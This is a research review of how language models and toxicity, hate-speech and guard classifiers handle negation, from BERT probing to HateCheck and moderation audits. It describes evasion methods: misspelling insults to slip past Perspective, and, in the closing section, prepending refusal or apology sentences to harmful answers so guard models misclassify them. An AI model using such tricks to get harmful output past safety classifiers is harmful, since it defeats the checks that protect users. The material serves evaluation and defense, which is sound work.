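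This result did much to establish the view that language models ignore negation, but there are reasons to read it narrowly. BERT's task was to predict words, and people have little reason to write that a robin is not a tree. In the 1983 experiment, an early electrical response in people's brains showed the same pattern as BERT, although people understand the sentences.

Ettinger also tried a few sentences that someone might actually say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", with "easy" and "difficult" as the endings. On the negated sentences, the smaller BERT model gave the true ending a higher probability 87.5% of the time and the larger one 100% of the time. Ettinger suspects that BERT did better because such statements are more common in its training text. This set has only 16 items, so the percentages are rough, but a model that always ignored "not" could not have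 produced them.

### What happens inside the model

A model may answer a negated prompt wrongly because it doesn't process the negation, or because it does but something else outweighs it. To distinguish these possibilities, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, wrote 648 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain a negation, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each pair has one answer that suits the affirmative prompt, such as "frog", and one that suits the negated prompt, such as "dog".

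To choose its next word, a language model gives every word in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. For a prompt $P$, the difference between the logits $\ell$ of two answers $a$ and $b$ is

$$\Delta(P; a, b) = \ell_P(a) - \ell_P(b)$$

If $P_+$ is the affirmative prompt with answer $y_+$, and $P_-$ is the negated prompt with answer $y_-$, then accuracy on negated prompts is the share of pairs for which

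$$\Delta(P_-; y_-, y_+) > 0$$

This means that "dog" has to beat "frog" after "not". Accuracy on affirmative prompts is the share for which "frog" beats "dog". Sensitivity is the share of pairs for which

$$\Delta(P_-; y_-, y_+) > \Delta(P_+; y_-, y_+)$$

A model counts as sensitive to negation if "not" moves its scores in the right direction, even if the change is too small to correct its answer. For example, "frog" might score 6 points above "dog" after the affirmative prompt, making it about 400 times as likely, and 2 points above after the negated prompt, making it about 7 times as likely. The model is sensitive to "not", but it still answers the negated prompt with "frog", which is wrong.

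Zhou and colleagues tested six base models, each with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Base models have been through pretraining but not the further training that produces a chatbot.

| Model | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity | Accuracy, negated, with later attention switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
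| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

The models got about half the negated prompts right, but adding "not" moved the scores in the right direction at least 95% of the time. The choice of answer words made little difference. When the researchers averaged over several suitable answers for each prompt, accuracy on negated prompts was between 53% and 64%, still far below accuracy on affirmative ones.

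High sensitivity is weak evidence by itself, because even a tiny shift counts. The last column is stronger evidence. These models process text in layers, and each layer has attention heads that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Zhou and colleagues switched off the heads from a certain layer onwards by restricting them to the current token and a meaningless token at the start. Accuracy on negated prompts rose by between 8 and 21 points in all six models. Removing components can't add knowledge about negation, so the earlier layers must already have held information that the later heads were overriding. The researchers call these later heads "shortcut" heads, because they promote words that usually go with the negated word, such as "frog" with "amphibian". The gains are probably somewhat overstated, since the researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts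 they report results on. Even with these gains, about a third of the answers were still wrong.

They also traced how two of the models reach a correct answer. In Llama-3.1, which has 32 layers, the first few layers move information about "not" to the position of the word it negates. Around layer 14, attention heads carry the result to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. The researchers considered whether the model suppresses words related to the negated concept or constructs a representation of the whole negated phrase, so that "not gas" leads to "solid". They translated the heads' outputs into the words those outputs favour and had another language model check them. They found signs of construction in more than 80% of examples and signs of suppression in more than 30%.

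The shortcut of relying on word associations seems to form early in pretraining. Zhou and colleagues tested versions of OLMo-2 saved at different stages of pretraining and found that accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply, then partly recovered. This is consistent with the model first learning which words go together and only later learning to correct for "not".

### The same weakness in chat models

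Newer and larger models make similar errors after the training that turns them into chatbots. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" For the questions a model first answered correctly, they counted how often it repeated that answer to the negated version, where it is necessarily wrong. The rate ranged from 37% for the largest Gemma 3 model to 71% for a small Llama model. It was about 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

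Some of these errors may be due more to the unusual questions than to negation. Hardly anyone asks "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a chatbot may have learned to treat such a question as a mistake. However, the researchers checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous.

Their measurements inside the models agree with those of Zhou and colleagues on the main point. In one Gemma model, they examined an attention head that helps to retrieve the original answer by attending to words like "Spain". The share of the head's attention on such words fell from 36% to 9% when the model handled the negation correctly, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated the original answer. The negation signal was present in the failed cases but too weak, and doubling the changes that negation caused in selected neurons stopped the model from repeating its answer in 41% of them.

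The two studies differ on how models find a right answer. Yoon and colleagues found that the model suppresses the original answer and promotes a default answer of the same type, such as "Paris" for capitals, largely regardless of which answer it has to avoid. Zhou and colleagues give construction the larger role. The studies used different models and kinds of prompt, so both accounts may be right for the cases they cover.

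In these experiments, adding "not" almost always changed the language models' scores, but the answer changed only when the shift was large enough to overcome the association between the other words. Many answers were therefore the same as if the models had ignored the negation, even though it had affected their scores. This also explains why models that were more confident in their original answer repeated it more often when the question was negated.

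### "Unhappy" and "not happy"

A prefix or suffix can also negate a word, as in "unhappy" or "careless", which linguists call affixal negation. This could be difficult for language models because they split words into tokens by frequency, not by meaning. Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting subword tokenization*, found that even the best tokenizer they tested kept the negative prefix or suffix as a separate token in only about 75% of words. The models still mostly handled affixal negation correctly. Given two examples, GPT-4 recognised 89% of affixal negations.

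Truong and colleagues also replaced words like "uninteresting" in film reviews with "not interesting". The average accuracy of three models in classifying the reviews' sentiment dropped slightly, which suggests that the single word is the stronger cue. However, the two forms differ slightly in meaning, since someone who is not happy may be calm rather than unhappy. The models also tended to predict negative sentiment for words with negating prefixes or suffixes, and two of them often labelled neutral words as negative.

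More recent results suggest that affixal negation is harder than single-word negation when a model has to reason about what a passage implies. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, tested models on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain negation. RoBERTa got 57.2% right when the negation was a single word such as "not" and 51.3% when it was affixal. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters got 60.5% and 56.4%, while BERT showed no difference. The passages also differed in other ways, so the comparison is less controlled than swapping "unhappy" for "not happy" in the same sentence.

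Tan and Blanco then gave the models extra training in predicting whether the next sentence of a Wikipedia article would contain a negation. RoBERTa's overall score rose from 54.1% to 68.0% with affixal examples and to 65.2% with single-word examples. Much of that improvement may not be due to negation, because extra training on ordinary pairs of sentences raised RoBERTa's score to 63.9%. But the ordinary pairs made the other three models in this comparison worse, while affixal examples improved all four.

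### What this means for classifiers

A classifier built on a pretrained model starts with a usable signal for negation and with strong word associations that compete with that signal. Fine-tuning can strengthen either the signal or the associations. Kassner and Schütze's true-or-false classifier learned to use "not" because every label depended on it, which is not the case for a toxicity filter trained on comments with few negated insults.

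If classifiers behave like the models that Yoon and colleagues tested, "not" should cancel a mild insult more often than a severe one, because the severe word is more strongly linked to the "harmful" label. False alarms on negated insults would then be most common for the most offensive words, though none of these studies tested this.

In the inference datasets, negation words became a sign of "contradiction" because crowd workers used them to write contradictions. The refusals in WildGuardMix are all labeled "harmless", which could similarly make "I can't" a sign of "harmless" and cause misses. A guard model that learned this would give negation too much weight, even though its underlying model tends to give it too little.

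The error rates themselves don't carry over to classifiers. Reward models and many safety classifiers output a score instead of predicting a word, and fine-tuning can change the later layers where Zhou and colleagues found the shortcut. The task is also different, because answering "What is not the capital of Spain?" requires a model to reject one city and name another, whereas a toxicity filter only has to recognize that the writer is denying the insult. LLM judges, and guard models that write out their verdicts, are closer to the models in these experiments because they answer by predicting words. But they choose from a few fixed labels, and it is an open question whether "unsafe" follows from an insult the way "frog" follows from "amphibian".

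The experiments on models' internal processing also cover only explicit negation, mostly "not" and "never". Apologies and hedges such as "I'm sorry, but" or "I'm not sure" may affect a classifier in other ways, since they can change its score without negating anything in the text that follows.

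## Negation in toxicity and hate speech detectors

Perspective's trouble with negated insults was apparent from the start. Its demonstration website opened on February 23, 2017. Four days later, according to the University of Washington, engineers there posted a paper describing two ways to make Perspective score comments wrongly.

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, started with nine abusive comments that Perspective's website offered as examples. They misspelled the insulting words or broke them up with punctuation in one set of copies, and negated the insults in another. The table shows six of the nine comments and the average for all nine.

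| Comment | Original score | Negated | Misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's stupid and wrong | 89% | 83% | 17% |
| They are stupid and ignorant with no class | 91% | 84% | 11% |
| They are liberal idiots who are uneducated | 90% | 83% | 15% |
| If they voted for Hilary they are idiots | 90% | 81% | 12% |
| Anyone who voted for Trump is a moron | 80% | 65% | 13% |
| Screw you trump supporters | 79% | 68% | 17% |
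| Average of all nine | 85% | 76% | 14% |

Negation lowered every score, as it should have, but only by 6 to 15 percentage points, which was much too little. Zhou and colleagues later found the same pattern in language models. Misspelling had a far larger effect, although people could still read the insults. Perspective therefore missed the misspelled insults and raised false alarms on the negated ones. Hosseini and colleagues present only the misspellings as an attack and list the negated comments separately as false alarms.

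Nine comments are too few to estimate an error rate, and some of them are still unfriendly after negation. "They are not liberal idiots who are uneducated" could still mean they are idiots of some other kind, and "not stupid and ignorant with no class" still contains "with no class". A score of 83% or 84% is hard to justify for either comment, but the right score is probably above zero.

### Deleting the negated insult

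Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018) tried negation on more comments in their study of polarity attacks, then tested a repair. They used the 24 comments that scored above 60% from the 155 samples on Perspective's website. They put "not" before the toxic nouns and adjectives and "don't" before the toxic verbs. This lowered the scores, but they remained high.

While Rodriguez and Rojas–Galeano were working, between February and September 2017, Perspective's scores for the original comments rose and its scores for the negated comments tended to fall, though the negated comments still scored above 50%. The two researchers suspect that the developers had improved the model's handling of negation. If so, the improvement was uneven, since "If they voted for Hilary they are not idiots" scored 81% in the University of Washington test and 86% in the two researchers' own test.

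Their fix is a filter that deletes negated insults before Perspective scores the comment. To build it, they scored every word of the 24 comments separately and listed those above 50%, which gave 23 toxic words and phrases. They then wrote a negated form of each for the filter to delete, such as "not stupid" or "not racist". The comment about Hilary voters becomes "If they voted for Hilary they are", and its score falls from 86% to 25%. Replacing "not idiots" with "clever" instead of deleting it gives 24%, so the broken grammar hardly affects the score.

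With the filter, most of the 24 comments fell below 50%. The exceptions contained words such as "dishonest", which Perspective had started to treat as toxic only after the researchers compiled their list. Any fixed list can become outdated in this way. The test was also easy, because the researchers drew the list from the same 24 comments they used to evaluate it.

Deleting negated phrases has an advantage over reversing their scores. In "You're not stupid, just cruel", deletion removes "not stupid" and leaves "just cruel" for Perspective to score. But deletion is safe only if the negated phrase is harmless, and some hateful statements, such as the claim that the lives of some group do not matter, consist of denying something good.

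Rodriguez and Rojas–Galeano's original filter would not change that claim, because "do not matter" isn't on its list, so Perspective would score it as usual. If someone extended the filter to delete every negated phrase, which is the obvious way to avoid maintaining a list, it would remove "do not matter" and leave only the name of the group and the word "lives". Perspective would then receive a harmless fragment of a statement it would probably have flagged. Even the short list has a risky entry, "not in hell". Someone who asks why a group of people is not in hell is wishing them harm, and the filter would delete the words that express this.

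The list of 23 terms is also too narrow to prevent many false alarms. "No Muslim deserves to die" denies a hateful claim without negating any of the listed terms, so the filter has no effect on it.

### Reversing the score of the negated words

*Not-in-Perspective* (Alexiou and Mertoguno, 2026) describes a wrapper that needs no list of insults. The wrapper prepares text for Perspective and then adjusts the scores that come back. Alexiou and Mertoguno presented the work in 2023 but didn't post the paper online until 2026, so its measurements are older than its date suggests.

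The wrapper first writes out contractions, so that "weren't" becomes "were not". It then uses a part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, to work out which words each "not" applies to. The scope can continue past commas and words such as "and", but it ends at a full stop. The wrapper cuts the comment into negated segments and other segments, asks Perspective to score each one, and combines the scores:

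$$TS = w_1 \cdot TS_1 + w_2 \cdot (1 - TS_2) + \dots, \qquad w_i = \frac{\text{words in segment } i}{\text{words in the comment}}$$

Here $TS_1$ is the toxicity score of an ordinary segment and $TS_2$ is the score of a negated one. The term $1 - TS_2$ is the reversal rule from sentiment analysis, adapted to a 0-to-1 scale.

Reversing the sentiment score of a neutral phrase leaves it neutral, because neutral is the middle of the scale. Toxicity scales put harmless text at the bottom, so reversing the score of a harmless phrase makes it look extremely toxic. Perspective gives "not changing" a score of 0.034, which reversal would turn into 0.966. Alexiou and Mertoguno therefore reverse a negated segment's score only if it is above 0.5. This fixes the problem, but it also means reversal can only lower scores. If Perspective gives a low score to an insult made by negating praise, such as "not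 clever", reversal won't correct it.

Their worked example is one of the nine comments from 2017, a remark about climate change that ends by saying that people who disagree are not idiots. Perspective alone gave it 0.80. The wrapper splits it into four segments:

| Segment | Words | Weight | Perspective's score | Score after reversal | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change is happening and it is | 7 | 0.333 | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.023 |
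| not changing | 2 | 0.095 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.003 |
| in our favor. If you think differently you are | 9 | 0.429 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.051 |
| not an idiot | 3 | 0.143 | 0.932 | 0.068 | 0.010 |
| Whole comment | 21 | 1 | | | 0.087 |

The paper reports 0.107, but a plain word count gives a different number. Both are far below the 0.5 cut-off, so the verdict is the same.

More than four-fifths of the improvement comes from averaging rather than from handling the meaning of "not". Averaging the same four segments without reversing any of them lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.21, and adding the negation lowers it only from 0.21 to 0.09.

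Averaging by word count is a doubtful way to measure abuse, because a long comment that is polite until a final insult is still abusive. The original version of the climate comment, which does call people idiots, shows the risk. It also contains "not changing", so the wrapper would split it too, into three segments. The last segment contains the insult and makes up 11 of the 20 words. If that segment scores 0.95, the whole comment gets 0.55, barely over the cut-off, although Perspective alone gives the whole comment 0.95. In a somewhat longer comment, the wrapper would miss the insult.

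The scope rule can also cause a detector to miss toxic text. Applied literally to "You're not stupid, just cruel", it would extend the negation past the comma to "cruel", and reversal would turn a score of 0.9 into 0.1.

Other versions of the wrapper avoid weighting by length. They estimate how much the insult contributes by asking Perspective to score the comment without its "not", then the insult alone, then everything else. One version assumes that the score of the whole is a fixed multiple $\zeta$ of the sum of its parts:

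$$TS_{\text{whole}} = \zeta \, (TS_{\text{rest}} + TS_{\text{insult}})$$

Suppose the comment scores 0.95 without its "not", the insult scores 0.93 and the rest scores 0.10. Then $\zeta$ is 0.95 / (0.93 + 0.10), or about 0.92. Reversing the insult's score gives 1 − 0.93 = 0.07, so the negated comment scores 0.92 × (0.10 + 0.07), or about 0.16.

Alexiou and Mertoguno also tried replacing negated words with their opposites and averaging Perspective's scores for the resulting sentences. This works badly for swear words, which have no opposites. It is also slow, because each negated word can have up to five replacements, so the number of sentences multiplies with every negated word.

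They compared the methods on 800 comments from two of Jigsaw's public datasets, after inserting "not" before the toxic words. "Accuracy" here is the share of these comments that a method scored as non-toxic.

| Method | First set (382 comments) | Second set (418 comments) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective alone | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Sum of segment scores, with reversal | 58% | 59% |
| Average weighted by word count, with reversal | 82% | 87% |
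| Weights estimated from Perspective's scores (two versions) | 72% and 84% | 76% and 86% |
| Replacement with opposites (two versions) | 42% and 37% | 40% and 40% |

The rise from 0.3% to over 80%, which looks like a near-complete repair, depends on how they built the test. They used a profanity filter and Perspective's own scores to choose which words to negate, inserted "not" before each one, and counted every resulting comment as harmless. They don't describe any check by human readers.

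Inserting "not" often fails to make a comment harmless. It may leave other abuse in place, and Alexiou and Mertoguno discuss a comment in which their procedure picked two words and left many highly toxic ones untouched. A "not" in front of a single word also doesn't necessarily deny the statement. If someone orders a person to do something degrading and calls them stupid, adding "not" before the rude words produces garbled English that most readers would still take as abuse. The test counts it as an error when Perspective correctly flags such a comment, so Perspective's true accuracy must be higher than 0.3%, but finding out how much higher would require relabelling the comments.

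The same assumption inflates the wrapper's score, because passing a comment that is still abusive counts as correct. The test set also contains no comments labelled toxic, so a program that passed everything would score 100%. The test therefore does not measure how many real insults the wrapper misses, which is the main danger of averaging. In this larger test, Alexiou and Mertoguno also left out the version that averages without reversing, on the grounds that it merely redistributes the scores. Including it would have shown how much of the gain is due to the treatment of negation.

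### Negated hate and counter-speech in HateCheck

A fairer test needs natural sentences, labels that people have checked, and both harmful and harmless examples of negation. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) has all three. It is a set of 3,728 short English texts for testing detectors of hate speech, which the researchers define as abuse aimed at people because they belong to a protected group. The texts are divided into 29 tests, each covering one way of expressing hate or one kind of harmless text that resembles it.

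Röttger and colleagues chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Five trained annotators then labelled every text. The researchers dropped any text for which fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label, along with other texts built from the same template.

Two of the tests concern negation. One contains hateful statements that negate something positive, such as the claim that a group's lives do not matter. The other contains harmless statements that negate something hateful, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". Two more tests cover counter-speech, which here means replies that quote or refer to hateful remarks in order to object to them.

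The researchers tested four detectors. Two were BERT models that they had fine-tuned on labelled tweets, one on about 25,000 assembled by Davidson and colleagues and the other on about 100,000 assembled by Founta and colleagues. The other two were commercial products, Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. For Perspective, the researchers used its score for attacks on identity, with a cut-off of 50%. The table shows the share of texts that each detector classified correctly.

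| Test | Texts | Right label | BERT (Davidson tweets) | BERT (Founta tweets) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denying something positive | 140 | hateful | 85.0% | 60.7% | 96.4% | 2.9% |
| Denying something hateful | 133 | harmless | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 173 | harmless | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 141 | harmless | 29.1% | 29.8% | 18.4% | 79.4% |

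Perspective classified only 5 of the 133 harmless denials correctly. This test used properly checked labels and realistic sentences, and its result confirms the main finding of the earlier studies.

Perspective flagged 96.4% of the hateful denials and 96.2% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them within these two tests, and its high score on the hateful ones doesn't show that it understood them. The other detectors did no better. The BERT model trained on the Davidson tweets flagged 85% of the hateful denials and 87% of the harmless ones, and the other BERT model flagged 61% and 88%. SiftNinja classified 96.2% of the harmless denials correctly, but only because it flagged almost nothing. It caught 9% of the hateful texts across the whole of HateCheck.

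Perspective passed 84% of neutral statements about groups and 54% of positive ones, such as "I love immigrants", so its false alarms on harmless denials must come largely from the hateful content being denied rather than from the mention of a group. It may also have given some weight to the negation of praise, since it flagged 46% of the positive statements and 96% of the denials of something positive. However, the two sets of sentences use different words, and some of the denials resemble slogans that Perspective could have learned as whole phrases.

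Counter-speech poses a similar problem, even when it doesn't contain a "not". Someone who writes "You have to stop calling Muslims disgusting" is reporting an insult in order to object to it, and a detector has to recognise the objection. Perspective flagged more than 80% of counter-speech, and the two BERT models flagged about 70%. SiftNinja flagged only about 20%, but that was more than twice the share of actual hate that it caught.

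Moderators who act on these false alarms remove comments by people defending victims of abuse, and some of those people may be victims themselves. Staff at several of the organisations that Röttger and colleagues interviewed had already raised this concern about moderation systems.

HateCheck cannot show why a detector fails, but comparing the two BERT models suggests that training data makes a large difference. The models have the same architecture and still differ by 24 points on hateful denials. Röttger and colleagues suggest adding more negated hate and counter-speech to the training sets. They also warn that passing a HateCheck test only shows the absence of one particular weakness.

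### Whether negation also causes misses

Evidence that negation makes detectors miss hate is much weaker. In HateCheck, the BERT model trained on the Founta tweets missed 39% of the hateful denials, compared with 34% of all hateful texts. The other BERT model and Perspective did better on hateful denials than on hate in general. Overall, these detectors caught hate that used negation about as easily as other hate.

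In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial services for both kinds of error in less artificial text. They sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024, using several datasets of labelled posts. These included HateXplain, whose posts are short and mostly explicit, and ToxiGen, which consists largely of machine-written statements that imply hostility without slurs.

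| Service | False alarms, HateXplain | Misses, HateXplain | False alarms, ToxiGen | Misses, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 44.2% | 20.0% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 76.8% | 4.0% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 61.2% | 10.3% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 41.1% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 42.3% | 20.6% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

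All five services raised many false alarms on the explicit posts, and four of them missed far more than they wrongly flagged on the implicit ones. This is what one would expect of classifiers that depend heavily on conspicuous words. (OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen is probably higher than the table suggests. Half of the texts are hateful, so the overall accuracy of 70.3% that the paper reports would imply a miss rate of about 54%.)

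To find out what caused the errors, Hartmann and colleagues took a 5% sample from these two datasets, 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses. They estimated how much each word in these texts contributed to the score using SHAP, which masks words and measures how the score changes. Two of the researchers then read the texts and assigned each error to a category. They attributed a miss to negation if, for example, a "not" had pushed the score towards "harmless".

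Negation accounted for few false alarms or misses. It explained 5% of Perspective's false alarms in the sample, 2% of Microsoft's and none of the other three services'. It explained 2% to 4% of each service's misses. Counter-speech explained more of the false alarms, at 6% to 9%.

These percentages are shares of all errors, so they stay small if few posts in the data deny something hateful, even if a service misclassifies all of those posts. They therefore don't show that the services had learned to handle negation, and Perspective's 5% here is compatible with its 96% in HateCheck. Assigning causes also took a good deal of judgement, and the two researchers' agreement was only moderate to substantial.

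The audit confirms that a "not" can contribute to a miss, but it examined existing posts, in which nobody had added the negation to get past a filter. Positive words accounted for more of the misses, at 4% to 9%. Alexiou and Mertoguno mention a 2018 experiment in which Gröndahl and colleagues found that adding one friendly but irrelevant word to hateful text was the most effective way to lower its score. This is deliberate evasion by added wording, but it relies on the detector giving positive words too much weight and involves no negation.

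The best-supported error for detectors of this period is the false alarm. Studies from 2017 and 2020 and the wrapper experiments all found it. In HateCheck, the detectors that flagged a substantial amount of text all wrongly flagged between 87% and 96% of harmless denials. None of this research shows that putting "not" in front of an insult reliably hides it. Fixes for the false alarms are a more plausible cause of missed abuse, since deleting negated words or reversing their scores can remove the evidence a detector needs.

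### Newer models and the closure of Perspective

Later researchers have tested general language models on HateCheck by prompting them to say whether a text is hateful. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) tested three fairly small models: Llama-3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Flan-T5-XL. Counter-speech was still the hardest category. Llama-3, the best of the three overall, misclassified 93.75% of the texts in which someone quotes a hateful remark to condemn it.

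Melis and colleagues also tried adding different definitions of hate speech to the prompt. Telling Mistral that offensive remarks about someone's personality or opinions do not count as hate speech reduced its error rate on misleading harmless texts from 35% to 23%, but raised its error rate on hate speech with disguised spelling from 21% to 29%. The instruction seems to have made the model less likely to flag any text, much as raising the threshold for flagging would.

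Larger and more recent models do far better. For *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song tested four models from Chinese developers in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracies on hateful and harmless texts, was between 95.3% and 96.6%.

Wang and Song's main results don't report negation separately, but the overall scores limit how many negated texts the models can have misclassified. HateCheck has 1,165 harmless texts, of which 133 deny something hateful. A detector that misclassified 128 of those 133, as Perspective did, and made no other mistakes would have a balanced accuracy of 94.5%. All four models scored higher, so each must have misclassified fewer than 128. Their error rates on negated hate are probably much lower than this maximum, since they also made mistakes elsewhere.

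MiniMax also did better than Perspective on counter-speech. It wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 texts that quote hate in order to challenge it (16%), while Perspective flagged 84%. In its explanations for these errors, MiniMax often identified the hateful phrase as a quotation but still counted it against the text.

Leftover negative words may still affect scores in a different task from the same study, in which the four models judged film reviews that people had minimally rewritten to change the verdict. The models were 78% to 90% accurate on reviews rewritten from negative to positive, compared with 94% to 98% on the other reviews. Incomplete rewriting may explain some of these errors, since the models' explanations often pointed to sarcasm or criticism that remained in the text.

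HateCheck has been public since 2020, so newer models may have seen it during training. Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama-3 had, because it did best on the test when they gave it no definition of hate speech. If the newest models have seen the test, their scores exaggerate how well they would do on new sentences. Prompted language models are also slower and more expensive than small classifiers, so their good results don't mean that the filters in everyday use have improved as much.

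Jigsaw will close Perspective at the end of December 2026, after which nobody will be able to check whether the final version still flags "not an idiot". The service is still running in early December, but Jigsaw stopped taking access requests in February and will not help users move to a replacement.

The published results don't form a reliable trend either. Hartmann and colleagues point out in their review of Perspective that Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The scores from 2017, 2020 and 2024 therefore come from different models with the same name. Hartmann's team has saved scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still study how Perspective scored those texts, but not how it would have scored new sentences.

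Other tools may repeat the service's mistakes after it closes. Detoxify, which the review describes as the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for its public competitions. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the writer's tone or intent, so it is likely to produce the same false positives when someone denies an insult.

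## Refusals and apologies attached to harmful answers

Adding a refusal to a harmful answer can cause a guard model or LLM judge to miss the harm, whereas adding "not" mostly caused false alarms in the studies of toxicity filters. A chatbot might decline a request and then supply the dangerous information anyway. The reply is just as harmful as it would be without the refusal, so the verdict should be the same in both cases.

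*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) describes a standard test of how well AI systems resist attempts to bypass their safeguards. Because a reply can open with a refusal and still help, the scoring rules treat a refusal only as an intermediate signal and base the verdict on whether the reply legitimises or enables harm. Attackers might also get a chatbot to add a refusal to a harmful answer, and a chatbot trained on a guard's verdicts could learn to do the same if refusals improved its scores.

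### Why a guard might trust a refusal

Feng and colleagues audited two datasets for training guard models, WildGuardMix and GR-Train, the latter of which belongs to the guard model GuardReasoner. Both have separate labels for whether a response refuses and whether it is harmful. The table counts the responses to harmful prompts.

| Labels | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
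| Compliance, harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

On these responses, a guard that labelled every refusal harmless and everything else harmful would be right 89% of the time in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train. Training therefore strongly rewards a guard for recognising refusals, and rewards it much less for checking what comes after them.

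The row is empty because of how the researchers made the data. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) sent each prompt to several language models with an added instruction to either refuse or comply. GPT-4 then labelled the responses, and the researchers re-sorted those that had not followed the instruction. This produced many clear refusals and clearly compliant responses, but the researchers never asked for a response that both refused and complied. An early version of their classifier also mislabelled answers containing caveats or warnings, so they had GPT-4 write more examples of such answers. Most were responses to harmless prompts, so the classifier had little chance to learn that a caveat can come before harmful advice.

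The audit counts labels rather than refusal phrases. If a response declined in its first sentence and then gave harmful instructions, GPT-4 may have labelled it as compliance, which would put it in the third row. The counts show that a guard could do well by treating refusals as safe, but the harmful examples may still contain refusal wording.

The two datasets also overlap. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) report in *GuardReasoner* that 86,759 of GR-Train's 127,544 examples come from WildGuardMix's training set. Similar results from guards trained on the two datasets are therefore not independent evidence.

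### Nine guards tested on the same harmful text

To test whether guards had learned this shortcut, Feng and colleagues took 282 harmful responses from WildGuardTest, the human-labelled test set that goes with the WildGuardMix training data. They added one sentence to each response and changed nothing else.

Three of the sentences were refusal cues based on the most common refusals in WildGuardMix: one plain, one with an apology and one with a greeting. Three others were controls that contained no refusal, such as an unrelated fact about geography. The controls were necessary because any extra sentence can change a verdict that was close to the cut-off.

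The researchers measured the detection failure rate:

$$\text{DFR} = \frac{1}{|D_H|} \sum_{x \in D_H} \max_{p \in P} I_p(x)$$

Here $D_H$ is the set of harmful responses and $P$ is the set of three sentences. $I_p(x)$ is 1 if the guard labels response $x$ harmful without sentence $p$ and harmless with it, and 0 otherwise. Because of the maximum, a response counts as a failure if any of the three sentences changes its label from harmful to harmless, so the rate describes an attacker who has three tries. The denominator includes harmful responses that the guard missed without any added sentence, which can't count as failures, so the rate can't exceed the share of harmful responses the guard originally caught.

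| Guard | Training data | Harmful responses caught, nothing added | Failure rate, refusal cues | Failure rate, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | undisclosed | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | undisclosed | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
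| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | undisclosed | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | undisclosed | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2.0 | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | derived from Aegis2.0 | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard had the highest failure rate with refusals and the lowest with controls, so added text alone does not explain its errors. The refusals reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. GuardReasoner made the same error even though it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

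The evidence is much weaker for some other guards. For the larger Llama Guard and the larger Qwen3Guard, refusals caused only about 2 percentage points more failures than the controls did, or about six responses out of 282. The difference was even smaller for the two Nemotron guards.

These rates are for sentences added at the start of a response. Refusals in the middle or at the end also caused failures, sometimes more often. On a second test set, with 394 harmful responses, WildGuard's failure rate was between 55% and 59% in all three positions. The smallest Llama Guard model failed on 8% when the refusal came first and on 39% when it came last. Feng and colleagues report controls only for sentences added at the start of WildGuardTest responses, so some of the failures in these other settings may be due to adding any sentence, rather than a refusal in particular.

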